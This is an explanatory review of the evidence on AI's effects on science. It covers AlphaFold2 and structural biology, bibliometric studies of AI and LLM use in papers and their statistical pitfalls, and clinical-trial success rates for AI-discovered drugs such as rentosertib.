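A shift in which proteins biologists study could still be very valuable, even if the number of papers stays the same. Hill and Stein cite an estimate that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, but approved drugs target only about 15% of these. Much research still focuses on proteins that were known before biologists mapped the human genome, partly out of habit. Predictions could make research more useful if they lead biologists to neglected proteins that matter in disease.

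*The Impacts of AI at Scale* (Yu, 2026) compared structural biologists with life scientists in other fields and found no change in the number of papers the structural biologists published, but citations to their new projects rose by 10%. These results fit a change in what researchers work on better than a general acceleration, although citations are only a proxy for scientific value.

### Early drug research

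To see whether the shift had reached drug development, Hill and Stein used ChEMBL, a public database of laboratory tests of how small molecules act on proteins. Such tests come years before a clinical trial. Hill and Stein estimated a relative rise of 2% in these data, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

The 95% interval for this estimate runs from a 22% fall to a 34% rise. The result is often reported as no effect, but the data are compatible with an effect as large as the one on basic research. The estimate is imprecise because only about 1% of the proteins had any such test between 2017 and 2024, and a few popular proteins account for most of the activity. Drug companies also keep many of their results private, so some of the earliest uses of AlphaFold2 would be missing from the database.

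If the effect really is small, a plausible reason is that a company won't test thousands of molecules on a protein until it has evidence that the protein matters in a disease, and the protein's structure alone doesn't provide this. For HIV, researchers first showed that the virus needs a certain enzyme to reproduce, which gave others a reason to work out the enzyme's structure. Basic research linking proteins with newly predicted structures to diseases has increased, so drug research may follow.

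### Researchers who use AlphaFold

Innovation Growth Lab (2025) compared people instead of proteins. Google DeepMind commissioned the study but did not control its method. The study matched researchers and laboratories that cite AlphaFold2 with similar ones that don't, by location, field and earlier publications, and compared how their output changed after the first citation. It also looked at researchers who had adopted other new methods in structural biology, because people who adopt any new method may be unusually ambitious.

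Individual researchers who used AlphaFold submitted 45% more protein structures than the comparison group, and 49% more that were the first for their protein. Laboratories that used it submitted 27% and 44% more, respectively. Researchers and laboratories that used most of the other new methods had little or no such advantage, which is evidence against the idea that ambitious people simply do more of everything. The large gain is specific to structures, since individual AlphaFold users published only 2.5% more papers and laboratories only 5.1% more.

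The evidence of progress toward clinical use is mixed. Papers linked to AlphaFold2 were about twice as likely as the baseline to be cited by a clinical article, and this association was about twice as strong as for other prediction methods. But for individual researchers and laboratories, Innovation Growth Lab found no significant link between AlphaFold2 and clinical citations. Only the group using non-AI prediction methods had a positive link. A clinical citation also shows only that a study involving patients or their samples mentioned the work, not that the work led to a treatment.

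Selection effects remain a serious concern. Even after matching, the laboratories that used AlphaFold2 had more structures and patents on average than the others. The date of adoption is also a problem, because structural biologists usually deposit a structure and write the paper about it at around the same time. Someone who solves a difficult protein may therefore cite AlphaFold2 for the first time just as their number of structures goes up, and the method would count that rise as an effect of adoption.

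These findings and Hill and Stein's flat total can both be right. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 belonged to papers citing AlphaFold2. As a simplified example, 100 laboratories that each solve ten structures a year produce 1,000 in total. If 20 of them adopt AlphaFold2 and rise to 13.3 structures each while the other 80 fall to 9.2, the adopters are 45% ahead but the total is still about 1,000. This could happen if the two groups compete for the same grants, staff and time at X-ray facilities, or if the adopters were already growing while the others shrank.

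The total might also have risen a little. If the other 80 laboratories stayed at ten structures each and the adopters rose to 14.5, the field would produce 9% more structures. Hill and Stein's counts vary from quarter to quarter and have no control group, so they could easily miss a gain of that size.

It is also uncertain which researchers benefited. According to Innovation Growth Lab, a 2024 draft of Yu's study found that AlphaFold2 narrowed the citation gap between more and less cited structural biologists. Hill and Stein describe the 2026 version as finding that the gap widened and that highly productive researchers were more likely to adopt AlphaFold2. Because the conclusion reversed between drafts, it is not yet a sound basis for policy.

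### New proteins or familiar ones

Researchers also disagree about which proteins laboratories now choose. Hill and Stein found almost no change overall, with the average confidence score of the proteins that laboratories solved falling by only one point. Qian (2026), as summarized by Hill and Stein, looked within narrow classes of proteins and found that structural biologists did move away from proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts very well, especially if few other scientists needed the structure. One would expect this shift if a good prediction sometimes makes the experiment unnecessary.

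Mohnen and Gans compared proteins by how much of their structure AlphaFold2 predicts with confidence. After its release, laboratories deposited 41% more structures of a fully covered protein, relative to one with no usable prediction. This figure is also relative, so it doesn't contradict the flat total. Very few proteins have no usable prediction, and the gap between the best-covered and worst-covered quarters of proteins is 14%.

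The increase came from proteins whose structures laboratories had already solved. Follow-up structures rose by 64%, and many showed the protein in a new shape or attached to another molecule, which AlphaFold2 doesn't predict well. First structures of proteins did not increase, and structures with a new type of fold fell by 62%. Mohnen and Gans worry that this may leave future AI systems weak on unusual proteins, because those systems will be trained on new structures. When they repeated the analysis with a made-up release date in 2016, they also found a decline in first structures, so part of this trend began before AlphaFold2.

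Sun and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. They grouped similar proteins into families and measured the share of new structures that were the first in their family. This share had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it stopped falling after AlphaFold2 came out. By late 2024, it was 4.4 percentage points above the old trend. The change was concentrated in papers that cite AlphaFold2 and in proteins with confident predictions. These structures fit their X-ray data slightly worse than others because their crystals gave poorer data, which suggests that researchers were using the tool on harder proteins.

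Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Sun and colleagues put proteins in the same family if their sequences are at least 70% identical, so a protein that is 60% identical to a solved one counts as new. Mohnen and Gans would treat it as close to existing knowledge, and they found that well-predicted proteins with a close solved relative became somewhat more likely to get a first structure. Laboratories may have moved on to new proteins related to familiar ones while neglecting the most remote ones.

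That doesn't resolve everything. Mohnen and Gans define a family more loosely, at 50% identity, and find that the number of first structures in a family fell by 49% for well-predicted proteins. Sun and colleagues have no control group for the laboratory structures, and they assume the earlier decline would have continued in a straight line. Mohnen and Gans compare well-predicted proteins with poorly predicted ones, but the two groups differ in many ways that the statistical controls may not capture. Their study provides better evidence on whether AlphaFold2 caused a change, but neither study is strong enough to dismiss the other.

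### What three to five years can reveal

A few years are enough to show whether scientists adopt a tool and whether it changes a particular step in their research. The best-established result in this literature is that researchers use predicted templates, because this change appeared quickly, in the proteins where it was expected, and researchers often recorded the template they used. Changes in the topics of published papers take longer to appear, and the data on them are still incomplete. Researchers can keep a deposited structure private for up to a year, and the SwissProt and ChEMBL data were too sparse to use for years after 2024, even though Hill and Stein downloaded them in late 2025.

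New treatments take much longer. Laboratories first reported the structure of the HIV enzyme protease in 1989, and US regulators approved saquinavir, the first drug to block it, in 1995. Six years was exceptionally fast, because regulators sped up their reviews during the AIDS epidemic. Drug development typically takes 10 to 15 years. A drug for a protein whose structure first became available in July 2021 would therefore reach patients in 2027 at saquinavir's pace, and between 2031 and 2036 at the usual pace.

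Waiting until then will make the comparison harder. Laboratories will have determined the structures of more of the treated proteins by experiment, and newer systems such as AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predict how proteins bind to drugs and other molecules. Several of these tools may have contributed to a drug approved in 2033, and research on the proteins that already had a structure in 2021 will have benefited from the newer tools too.

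## Papers and citations

To study AI across science, rather than one tool in one field like AlphaFold, researchers use bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications. They count papers, authors and citations. Databases cover hundreds of millions of papers but don't record which authors used AI, so researchers have to infer it. Errors in the inference can make AI appear to have an effect when it has none.

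### Detecting AI use

One method uses a language model to classify whether research used AI, based on each paper's title or abstract. This suits detecting AI used as a research method, such as a neural network that classifies X-rays, but authors often mention such methods only in the body of the paper. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) classified about 227 million works by their abstracts. A further check of about 350,000 *PLOS ONE* papers found AI methods in 2.1% of abstracts but 7.6% of full texts.

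The missed papers end up in the comparison group, but they are too few to change its average much. A bigger problem is that authors probably mention AI in the abstract when they consider it a selling point, so the study measures what happens to those papers rather than to all papers that use AI.

LLMs used for writing leave a different trace, because they favor certain words. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimated how common each of 379 such words would be without LLMs by extending its trend from 2018 to 2022. If p is the predicted share of papers containing a word and q is the actual share, then

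share of papers written with LLM help ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p)

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with the 33% expected without LLMs, so LLMs helped write at least 25% of the abstracts. Combining many words gives a higher and more accurate estimate, which was 89% for full papers.

This method assumes that human vocabulary would have followed its old trend without LLMs, although people may pick up words from LLMs or start avoiding them. The telltale words also change over time. In abstracts from the publisher MDPI, "enhance" rose from 3.1% in 2021 to 11.6% in 2025, while "delve" peaked at 0.3% in 2024 and fell back to 0.1%, according to *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026). A detector with a fixed list of words may therefore miss more users each year. Word counts also work much better for a large group of papers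 than for a single one, and they don't detect an author who uses an LLM only for coding. If nearly nine in ten papers involve LLMs, few non-users are left for comparison.

Citations to a tool identify the tool exactly. But counting them misses people who use the tool without citing it, probably including many AlphaFold users, and includes authors who mention the tool without using it.

### Three times as many papers

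The best-known study of this kind is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* by Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), which *Nature* published in 2026. It covers 41,298,433 papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, chemistry, geology, materials science, medicine and physics. A language model trained on papers from AI journals and conferences classified 310,957 of the study's papers (0.75%) as using AI. Its classifications agreed well with those of human experts (F1 score of 0.875).

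Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Early-career scientists who used AI became team leaders 1.37 years sooner than those who didn't. On average, papers that used AI received almost twice as many citations a year as other papers.

Most of this evidence is about methods other than LLMs. The most common include support vector machines, an older type of machine learning, and principal component analysis, a statistical technique that predates computers. The results for papers published since 2023 are similar, but that period is too short to follow researchers' careers.

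The study counts anyone with at least one AI paper as an AI user, so prolific authors are more likely to be counted as users even if AI doesn't help them publish. Suppose AI has no effect and 0.75% of papers use it at random. A scientist who writes five papers has a 4% chance of being counted as a user, and one who writes 50 has a 31% chance. If half of all scientists write five papers and the other half write 50, the "users" will average about 45 papers, almost twice the average of about 24 for "non-users".

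To deal with selection effects, Hao and colleagues compared 11,019 scientists who started using AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had a similar early record but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users were publishing 9.61% more papers and receiving 24.45% more citations. In the full sample, AI users published 202% more papers. Much of the difference between the two estimates could be because productive scientists adopted AI first, although the matched scientists may also differ from the full sample in other ways.

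Even 10% may be too high. Scientists who write more papers later on are more likely to use AI in at least one of them, which would remove them from the "never used it" group. Joining a well-funded laboratory in the third year might also lead a researcher both to start using AI and to publish more. Hao and colleagues conclude from the matching that AI contributes to the advantage, but acknowledge that they can't fully establish causation.

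### Before and after the first detection

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the same authors' output before and after they adopted LLMs, which controls for any permanent differences between users and non-users. They used 2.1 million preprints posted between 2018 and mid-2024, and dated each author's adoption to the first abstract that their detector flagged. After adoption, output rose by 36.2% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 52.9% on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% on SSRN (social science).

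Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions had the largest gains, about 89% on both bioRxiv and SSRN. Authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries gained between 23.7% and 46.2%. Kusumegi and colleagues attribute this difference to the extra effort of writing in a second language. They inferred who was doing so from names and affiliations because they had no data on native languages.

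Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that dating adoption from an author's first flagged preprint produces an increase in output even if LLMs have no effect. If an author averages one preprint a month and a detector flags 20% of preprints at random, the months before the first flag average only 0.8 preprints, because by definition they contain no flagged ones. Later months can include flagged preprints and average one, so the author's output seems to rise by 25% after "adoption" although nothing has changed. If the detector flags 30% of preprints, the false increase is 43%.

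They then repeated the analysis on real arXiv data. With an LLM detector, the average rise was 0.36 on a logarithmic scale, or about 43%. When they instead flagged abstracts containing the ordinary words "data", "paper" or "find", the rise was 0.37, or about 45%. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of this research, correctly notes that the criticism shows only that this design can't identify a benefit from LLMs, not that there is none. Kusumegi and colleagues had warned that they did not establish causation and that the timing of adoption might depend on productivity.

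Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025), in *Can GenAI Improve Academic Performance?*, matched 8,120 social scientists whose use of LLM-associated words rose after ChatGPT's release with 24,360 similar authors whose use did not. The LLM users published about 15% more papers in 2023 and 36% more in 2024, according to ProMarket (2026). This design is better because it doesn't depend on the month of first detection, but it may have a milder form of the same problem, since an author who publishes more papers after 2022 has more chances to use one of these fairly rare words.

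| Comparison | Additional papers |
|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues, all AI users and non-users | 202% |
| Hao and colleagues, matched on early career | 10% |
| Kusumegi and colleagues, after the first flagged abstract | 36% to 60% |
| Renault and colleagues, after the first abstract with an ordinary word | About 45% |
| Filimonovic and colleagues, matched authors | 15% to 36% |
| Anthropic's randomized trial of a coding agent | No significant change |

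Natural experiments on how AI tools affect papers and citations are hard to find. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) found that scientists in countries without legal access to ChatGPT used it more for writing papers than scientists elsewhere, so those countries make a poor comparison group.

Counting all papers can test for an effect without an LLM detector. If 30% of authors adopted LLMs and each wrote 36% more, the total would rise by about 11% above its trend. Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, found no such rise outside computer science between 2022 and late 2025, when submissions grew by 8% a year, about arXiv's historical rate. Growth might have slowed without LLMs, but the result makes a large early effect less likely.

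Since December 2025, soon after more capable agents came out, arXiv submissions outside computer science have run 17% above trend, with the largest excess in mathematics. In October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, citing an increase in thin, fragmented and machine-written papers. The excess is much better evidence of increased output than the earlier studies provide, but it is not evidence that the extra papers contain discoveries.

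### Polished writing as a sign of quality

Editors and reviewers have often taken careful, complex prose as a sign of careful research. To test whether this still works, Kusumegi and colleagues measured complexity by sentence and word length, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a proxy for quality. More complex preprints were more likely to be published if they were written without LLMs, but less likely if they were written with them. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference followed the same pattern.

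Authors who let an LLM write more of the text may have weaker results to report, so the pattern does not show that LLMs make research worse. Filimonovic and colleagues found that LLM users published in slightly more influential journals than before (by 1.3% in 2023 and 2.0% in 2024). But once good prose takes little effort, editors lose a quick way to sort submissions just as the number of submissions grows. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on authors' reputations, which would cancel some of the benefit to researchers who write in a second language.

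### Whether research topics are narrowing

Hao and colleagues also report that AI reduces the range of topics scientists study by 4.63%. To measure this, they used a language model to convert each paper into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects are close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from a field, found the center of each group, and measured the distance from the center to the farthest paper:

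knowledge extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

where pᵢ is the position of paper i and c is the average position of the group. They repeated this 1,000 times for each field. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers, which were more concentrated in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the subfields.

The 4.63% is a difference in distance and does not mean that 4.63% of topics have disappeared. The measure depends entirely on the farthest paper in each sample, although a second measure that uses the whole distribution also showed that AI papers are more concentrated. A more serious limitation is that AI papers are selected for sharing a type of method. A thousand papers that used electron microscopes would probably also be closer together than a thousand random ones.

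The comparison does not show that science as a whole has narrowed either. A field can gain a cluster of AI papers without losing its other topics, unless researchers leave those topics to work on ones better suited to AI. Some may be doing so, since AI is more common in topics with plentiful data, and the correlation between AI use and data availability rose from 0.24 in the era of traditional machine learning to 0.43 in the era of LLMs.

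In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at whole fields instead. They used 2.5 million full texts to measure how much the vocabulary of randomly paired papers differed in each year from 2015 to 2025. The difference stayed about the same in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but this decline began long before ChatGPT and slowed slightly after 2021. Biomedical papers seemed to become much more alike after 2022, but most of this came from standard passages about licensing, data and authors' roles. After the researchers filtered out 105 such phrases, the trend was much flatter.

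*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) studied more than a million papers and found that AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than other papers to rank in the top tenth for creativity, defined as a combination of novelty and citations. Part of this difference may come from the definition, because a chemistry paper that applies a neural network combines two distant fields almost automatically, and AI papers get more citations anyway.

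These findings are compatible, because papers can combine ideas in unusual ways while still concentrating on the same data-rich problems. The evidence that AI papers are concentrated is fairly good. Castro-Torres and colleagues also found that, in most fields, the five most popular topics accounted for about 20 percentage points more of the AI papers than of other papers. But the evidence that AI has narrowed science as a whole is weak.

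### Disruption and retractions

Some researchers use citations to estimate what kind of contribution a paper made. The disruption index, as *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) describes it, is based on whether later papers cite a paper alone or together with its references. In its usual form,

D = (f − b) / (f + b + r)

where f is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and r is the number that cite only the references. If f is 6, b is 2 and r is 12, then D is 0.2. A high value suggests that the paper replaced earlier work, and a low one that it built on it.

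Hao and colleagues found that AI papers had lower disruption scores despite their higher citation counts. This fits the idea that AI mostly helps develop existing fields, but longer reference lists could also lower the scores, because they make later papers more likely to cite both a paper and one of its references. In a 2024 paper listed in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli argued that citation inflation biases the disruption index. A paper with a low score can also still be useful. For example, confirming that an existing drug works for a second disease could help many patients without making any earlier paper obsolete.

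Retractions are a more direct sign of whether findings hold up. Castro-Torres and colleagues found higher retraction rates for AI papers in every field of the social sciences and humanities, and in every health field except veterinary science. Among the health fields where AI papers had the higher rate, dentistry had the smallest gap, with 0.92 retractions per 1,000 AI papers and 0.44 per 1,000 comparison papers. Results in the life sciences were mixed, and AI papers had the highest rate in only four of 17 fields in the physical sciences and engineering.

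Retractions are too rare to be a good measure of reliability. More than 99.9% of the AI papers in dentistry have not been retracted, but nobody has tried to replicate most of them. The higher retraction rate of AI papers could mean that they contain more errors, that they attract more scrutiny, or that people who fabricate papers prefer fashionable methods. Replicating a random sample of AI papers and similar papers without AI would be a much better test.

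### How the counts can rise without faster discovery

Suppose a laboratory takes two years to reach a finding and four weeks to write it up. An LLM that halves the writing time makes the paper available two weeks earlier, a gain of about 2%. If the laboratory's output of papers rises by a third, faster research is unlikely to be the reason. The laboratory may be writing up minor results that it would once have left unpublished. Publishing them can be useful if they include failed experiments. It may also be dividing each finding among more papers.

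More papers produce more citations. A field that publishes 1,000 papers a year with 30 references each makes 30,000 citations. If LLMs help it publish 1,500 papers with 36 references each, it makes 54,000, an 80% increase even if there are no new findings. Bekkerman and colleagues found that reference lists grew in all five fields they studied. Recent growth was faster in the health and life sciences, where they suspect LLMs are helping with literature reviews.

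Some of these references don't exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found that invented references are more common in subfields with more LLM writing, with a correlation of 0.441. An invented reference doesn't add to a real paper's citation count, but it shows that the author cited something without reading it, and authors may also cite real papers without reading them.

Fashion affects which papers get cited. Hao and colleagues compared AI with nanotechnology, another field that grew from almost nothing, and found that nanotechnology papers eventually lost their citation advantage while AI papers have kept theirs. This is some evidence that AI's advantage isn't just fashion, though several waves of new methods have also helped keep AI fashionable. Papers that introduce a tool can also collect thousands of citations from its users. These citations are good evidence that people use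 the tool, but not that it speeds up their discoveries.

Finally, crowded topics generate citations. If ten groups race to analyze the same dataset, they produce ten papers that later authors may cite together, even if one would have been enough. Hao and colleagues found signs of this overlap. Papers that cite the same AI paper are 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cite the same non-AI paper, and some that don't cite each other are on nearly identical subjects. They note that overlapping work can also help by confirming results.

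### The case for counting

Publication records cover more of science than any other kind of evidence. A database includes researchers in every country, even those who would never join a trial, while a trial can follow a few hundred volunteers. The records go back decades, so researchers can check whether a change began before the tool existed. Bekkerman and colleagues used them to find that computer science was already becoming less diverse before ChatGPT. Researchers can also use publication counts to quickly rule out some claims, such as the claim that scientific output doubled in 2023.

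Citations from outside academic research come closer to measuring whether a finding is used. When a patent cites a paper, the finding was probably relevant to an invention, and a citation in a clinical trial report suggests that the finding mattered to research on patients. These citations are harder to inflate by writing more academic papers. They are still proxies, because many patents never become products and many trials fail.

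Such citations also take years to accumulate. A paper written with an LLM in 2025 has had little time to influence a patent or a clinical trial, so for now these measures are more useful for assessing older machine learning methods, which scientists have used for decades.

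## Drugs in clinical trials

Clinical trials measure progress toward a treatment directly, while citations in clinical papers are only indirect evidence of it. Before a company can sell a new drug, it has to show in trials with patients that the drug works and is acceptably safe, and most candidates fail.

### From first dose to approval

Drug developers choose a target, usually a protein involved in the disease, and look for a molecule that acts on it. Trials in people begin once the molecule has done well in laboratory and animal tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* lists figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each trial phase.

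| Phase | Participants | Main question | Duration | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

Multiplying these shares gives about 6%, so roughly one in 16 drugs that enter Phase 1 gets through all three phases. The phases together take less than seven years, but a successful drug takes 10.5 years on average from Phase 1 to approval, according to ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024). The regulator's review and the waits between trials explain some of the difference. The waits between trials took up about 17 months of a program, down from 32 months in 2022, as Levy reports in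 *IQVIA 2025 report sizes up trends in new drug launches, other areas*.

A Phase 3 trial is the strictest downstream test of anything an AI system helps to produce. Researchers randomly assign patients to receive the drug or not, and usually neither the patients nor their doctors know who got it. The company has to name the main outcome in advance, and a regulator then examines the data. A trial can show that a drug works, but not that chemists working without AI would have taken longer to find it or would have found a worse one. Testing that requires comparing many AI-discovered drugs with many others, and selection effects can bias the comparison because drugs aren't randomly assigned to be discovered with or without AI.

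### Success rates in Phase 1 and Phase 2

Jayatunga and colleagues made the best-known comparison in 2024. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 biotech companies built around AI and found 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015. Of these, 24 had Phase 1 results and 10 had Phase 2 results by the end of 2023. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts behind the widely quoted percentages.

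| | Successes | Rate | Exact 95% interval | Historical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 | 88% | 68% to 97% | 40% to 65% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12% to 74% | About 40% |

Chance would not easily explain a Phase 1 result this high if the historical rate was 65% or lower. The result is borderline against the FDA's figure of 70%, which falls inside the interval.

The Phase 2 result is compatible with AI more than halving the success rate or nearly doubling it. Even if the true rate for AI drugs were the industry average of 29%, ten drugs would produce four or more successes about a third of the time. Some analysts still see an improvement, including the investment data firm PitchBook, which compared the 40% with that average, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*.

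The number of drugs needed to settle this follows from a standard formula. To distinguish success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a study needs

drugs per group ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Reliably detecting a difference between a 40% Phase 2 success rate for AI-discovered drugs and a 29% rate for others would take Phase 2 results from about 290 drugs in each group. If the industry's rate were known exactly, about 140 AI-discovered drugs would be enough. By July 2025, only 117 AI-enabled candidates had entered human trials, according to the website *Number of Diseases Cured by AI*. A real improvement of 11 percentage points in Phase 2 success would be worth billions of dollars, but it could easily go undetected for years.

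The usual explanation for the difference between the phases is that they test different things. Phase 1 mainly tests how safe a molecule is and how the body handles it, as *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out, while Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. AI may therefore be good at designing molecules that are safe and that the body handles well, but no better than people at choosing targets.

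That explanation is plausible, but the same figures could arise even if AI made no difference to the molecules. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports Bender and colleagues' observation that most AI programs work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. If an earlier drug has blocked a protein in thousands of people without serious harm, a second drug that blocks it is more likely to pass Phase 1, whether or not AI designed it. Comparing AI-designed and conventional molecules aimed at the same targets would help separate the two explanations, but Jayatunga and colleagues' historical rates don't allow that comparison.

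### What counts as AI-discovered, and as a success

Jayatunga and colleagues included small molecules, vaccines, and antibodies and other biological drugs in their count of AI-discovered drugs. They also included drugs against targets that AI had found and existing drugs that AI had matched to a new disease. An existing drug may already have a safety record in people, so passing Phase 1 again is weak evidence of AI's skill at designing molecules. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies differ in what they call AI-discovered, which can range from drugs where AI helped find a starting molecule to drugs where it was involved throughout.

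Success is defined just as loosely. DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder from Exscientia and Sumitomo, entered trials in January 2020 and is often called the first AI-designed drug to reach them. Its developers dropped it after Phase 1 despite a good safety profile, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*. Whether it counts as a Phase 1 success depends on whether success means acceptable safety or moving on to Phase 2. In a group of 24 drugs, reclassifying one changes the success rate by about four percentage points.

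Much of the outcome data came from the companies themselves, which have more reason to announce a good result than a discontinued drug. If four more drugs had finished Phase 1 and been dropped without an announcement, the success rate would be 21 of 28, or 75%. Small companies may also push a mediocre drug into Phase 2 because they have nothing else to offer investors, which would raise the Phase 1 success rate.

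The analysts have commercial interests. Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises drug companies, carried out the analysis, and Meier, Markey and van Langen presented it for the firm in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* PitchBook sells data to investors in these companies. These interests are a good reason to want an independent list of drugs with the criteria fixed in advance, though they don't make the counts wrong, and BCG interpreted the Phase 2 results cautiously.

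### IQVIA's comparison of small companies

IQVIA, which runs clinical trials for drug companies and sells data about them, made a better comparison. Its researchers checked which programs at small biotech companies had really used AI and compared them with programs at companies of the same type and size that had not. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that 75% of the programs that used AI succeeded in Phase 1 in the most recent three-year window. Roland, a research director at IQVIA, calls this a substantial advantage over the other group. The two groups had about the same success rate in Phase 2, and too few drugs had finished Phase 3 to compare.

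Comparing against current programs at similar companies avoids some of the problems with a historical average, such as changes in how companies run trials. But Roland describes the AI group only as relatively small, and gives neither its size nor the other group's Phase 1 rate. The size greatly affects how precise the AI group's success rate is. If 15 of 20 programs succeeded, for example, the 95% interval would run from 51% to 91%.

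Roland makes the sensible argument that if AI were only rushing weak drugs into trials, more drugs would fail in Phase 2. But the change could be hard to see in a small group of programs. Suppose 100 drugs enter Phase 1, 50 pass, and 30% of those pass Phase 2, which leaves 15. If 75 pass Phase 1 and the Phase 2 rate stays at 30%, about 22 are left. For only 15 to be left, the Phase 2 rate would have to fall to 20%, and a drop of that size could go unnoticed with so few programs.

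Selection bias is also still a problem because the comparison matches companies but not drug targets. Most of the AI-enabled programs used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target, and fewer used it to find a target.

The same report found that development across the industry slowed in 2025, with total timelines as long as at any point in the past decade. The gaps between trials grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), and the median time to enroll patients was more than 16 months, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026). This shows that a drug company can adopt AI widely in its laboratories while its trials take longer than before. It doesn't show that AI fails to save time, because AI-enabled programs are too small a part of the industry.

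### Rentosertib

The most informative case is rentosertib, a pill from Insilico Medicine for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. One Insilico program, PandaOmics, picked a protein called TNIK as the target, and another, Chemistry42, designed a molecule to block it, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*. A lead investigator says that nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. Its trials therefore test the AI's choice of target as well as its chemistry, which is true of few other AI drugs.

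Santoro (2026) notes that Insilico reports going from target to drug candidate in about 18 months for roughly $2.6 million, compared with four to six years traditionally. The time saved depends on which estimate of the usual time is used. BioSpace cites a survey that puts it at 2.5 to four years, compared with 12 to 18 months for 22 of Insilico's candidates. Neither estimate of the usual time comes from a team that worked on TNIK without AI.

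The Phase 2a trial had 71 patients at 21 sites in China, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. Each took 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, 60 mg once a day or a placebo for 12 weeks. The main outcome was safety. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, which falls as the scarring gets worse. Forced vital capacity rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients on 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in those on placebo, a difference of about 119 mL.

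This result is encouraging, especially since the improvement grew with the dose, but each group had only about 18 people, so a 500 mL change in one patient's capacity would move the group's average by about 28 mL. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that develops over years.

Companies often run a larger Phase 2b trial before Phase 3 to confirm the effect and choose the dose. Insilico skipped this step in China while preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. The time this saves comes from a business decision. Skipping the trial also means the case for Phase 3 is based on 71 patients.

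The Phase 3 trial of rentosertib is much like any other. About 320 patients over 40 will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors will know which, according to Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026). Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said the company can reach a candidate in 9 to 18 months, but from then on, development moves at the same pace as everyone else's.

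The first Phase 3 patient received a dose in September 2026, and the trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. A lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase 3 if all goes well, but 2030 is more realistic than 2029 given when the results are due. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that the first trial in people began in 2021. Approval in 2030 would therefore take about nine years from the start of Phase 1, a little faster than the average of 10.5 years.

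### Zasocitinib

No regulator in the US or the EU had approved an AI-discovered drug as of November 25, 2026, according to *Number of Diseases Cured by AI*. Zasocitinib, Takeda's pill for psoriasis, is the closest to approval among the drugs sometimes called AI-discovered. The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

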